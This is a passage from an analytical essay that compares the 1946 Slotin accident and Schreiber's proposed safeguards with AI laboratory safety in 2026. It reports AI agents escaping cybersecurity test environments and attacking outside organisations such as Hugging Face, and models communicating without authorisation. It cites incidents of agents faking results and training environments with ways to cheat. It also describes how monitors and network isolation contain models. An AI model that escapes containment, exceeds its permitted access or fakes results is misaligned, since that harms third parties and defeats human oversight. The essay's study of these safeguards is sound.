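These runs weren't alike, since four of the six were attempts at the same exercise. The sum still shows why a risk too small to matter at a bench can matter a great deal in an automated laboratory. Anthropic makes a similar point about cybersecurity tests, which reward a model for persistence and working round obstacles and which testers repeat many thousands of times.

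An AI laboratory can also do the hundreds of clean runs that Slotin would have needed to show that his risk was small, without exposing anyone at a bench to that risk. But the result is useful only if somebody checks that each run was clean, and it is weak evidence about the next model if that model is more capable.

### Release dates, war and habit

Staff at Los Alamos hurried in 1945 because of the war, and in 1946 perhaps mostly out of habit. AI companies now face pressure from release dates and competitors, which affects even work that customers never see.

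In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and returned them to use only after fixing them. The freeze shows that a company competing with others can stop part of its work when it thinks a fault is serious enough.

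A laboratory can change its own practices, as Los Alamos did within a year of Slotin's death, but no single AI company can end the competition. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter requesting government help to build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. Both companies endorsed the letter. Some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses that followed, but both companies had also just had embarrassing incidents, so the letter's effect is hard to judge.

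Competition cannot fully explain these incidents, because AISI has no product to launch and its agents also acted against outsiders, during what it called a routine evaluation. Cybersecurity testers in both companies and government seem to have underestimated what their own tests could do.

### Writers who apply Vaughan's idea to AI

The best-known attempt to apply the normalisation of deviance to AI concerns products rather than safety tests. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) endorses Johann Rehberger's essay arguing that companies are getting used to trusting the output of language models, although it is unreliable and attackers can manipulate it. They let that output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, and they relax or drop human supervision because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they confuse the absence of a successful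 attack with good security.

Rehberger reasonably applies Vaughan's broader definition, in which success makes a doubtful practice seem normal, to companies that have seen no damage yet. Vaughan's account of Challenger fits these companies less well, because NASA's engineers had seen physical damage and wrote down why they accepted it. The companies are closer to Slotin's position before the accident.

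Anthropic's cybersecurity tests fit Rehberger's description in one respect. The company admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Months without an alarm could easily have made that layer seem enough. But Anthropic did not know the connection was open, so its staff had no warning sign to explain away.

OpenAI had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team had noticed the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the attack in August. Vaughan would call the May observation a weak signal. One missed signal does not show that OpenAI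 had come to accept such behaviour. Showing that would take evidence that staff had seen it repeatedly and judged it tolerable.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on a wider set of disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak. It argues that people wrongly regard such events as freak accidents, when the hazards were well known beforehand and social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them. This pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since every organisation also knows of hazards that never cause a disaster.

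The paper's practical advice is more useful. It recommends that organisations be able to trace each safety requirement and who is responsible for it. A named person with a written duty to check could have cleared up the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about whether the tests were online. In his letter, Casar asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

In December 2025 Willison wondered whether anyone would care about such weaknesses before an attack caused real economic harm. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 differed from the attacks he had in mind, but they partly answer his question. Both companies paused work and tightened their controls only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

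### Tests by outsiders

Fences and armed guards kept outsiders away from Slotin's core, so nobody could have tested the laboratory's safety without its permission. AI companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their computer systems, under rules about what they may access. A dispute in October 2026 showed that those rules can be hard to apply.

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT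 systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws, but the two companies dispute whether it kept to the terms. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's, gives Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules or truthfully disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

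The two sides also describe the timing differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into its own software before turning to the outside supplier's. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours covered only the successful attempt. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

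Both companies had an interest in how the story came out. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Anthropic had reason to downplay the intrusion. The most useful opinion came from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

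In both the intrusion and the faulty cybersecurity tests, the weakness lay with a supplier. An AI company's safety depends partly on contractors whose settings its staff may never see, whereas Los Alamos controlled its own buildings, core and counters.

Researchers who test AI models face a different risk. A company may close their accounts or sue them, because a test for dangerous behaviour can look like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules. They also wanted protection against account suspensions, since a legal promise is of little use to researchers who have lost access to the model.

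American law offers only part of this protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people doing good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it gives less protection to someone testing whether a model behaves dangerously.

A safe harbour would probably not have settled the Cathedral dispute, because it would protect researchers who follow the rules, and the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral did. Anthropic can permit attacks on its own systems, but not normally on those of its suppliers. A workable scheme would need someone independent to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and requiring records of the test would make that decision much easier.

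The UK institute had good intentions and expert staff, but its tests still produced attempts against real people and organisations. A safe harbour should therefore cover tests that researchers have contained properly, but not excuse harm to third parties just because the purpose was research.

### Schreiber's safeguards in AI laboratories

Several safeguards that Schreiber proposed in 1946 now have close counterparts in AI testing. Most of these counterparts were introduced or tightened after the incidents disclosed in July. The clearest example is the guidance for outside testers that Anthropic published at the end of August. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

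Schreiber thought Slotin should have tried the mechanical steps without the plutonium first. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in its sealed environment before the real evaluation begins. This check should run without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Unlike a dry run, it involves the hazardous object, which here is the model. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models are more likely to go outside an exercise they cannot complete.

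Automatic monitoring can play a similar role to the observer with a duty to stop the experiment. When Anthropic's internal monitor detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could be more effective than any observer at Los Alamos, because the monitor does not have to interrupt a respected expert and has far longer to act than a person at Slotin's bench would have had.

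Network isolation is a fairly good counterpart to remote control. Testers should block network access by default and confirm that it is blocked before every evaluation. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody allows it. This resembles the laboratory's decision to let gravity pull a core away from its reflector, because both systems default to the safer state when nobody acts.

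The transcripts of an AI test provide the complete record that Schreiber wanted, in far greater detail, but the difficulty now is reading them. Los Alamos had no record of Slotin's earlier runs. Anthropic had a record of its January incident but did not find it until August.

AI companies have only a partial counterpart to Schreiber's file on every assembly. They publish system cards, but each describes only one model and omits much of the detail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

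Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. It gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate, wide access to transcripts, and permission to speak to employees, who may share confidential information. In 1946 the fullest report on the accident came from Schreiber, a colleague and witness who thought he shared the blame. But Anthropic agreed to METR's investigation voluntarily, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

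AI safety reviewers mostly lack the veto that Schreiber wanted reviewers to have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a launch, but the company's leaders can overrule it. METR could criticise Anthropic's August report but could not stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Microsoft's refusal to offer Grok 4 to all its cloud customers came closer to a veto, but it covered only Microsoft's own service.

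AI companies have largely rejected Schreiber's warning against routine, and for good reason. Automated tests are useful because a company can run them thousands of times on every version of a model. The warning still applies to new kinds of test and to tests of much more capable models. These tests may look like familiar work, as mixing in a wider tank did at Tokaimura.

In 2026, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. This put more people on these problems, whereas Schreiber wanted to remove people who had grown too comfortable with the risks. No AI company is known to remove people for that reason. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. It is making warnings harder to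 dismiss, and Schreiber might also have reassigned the reviewers.
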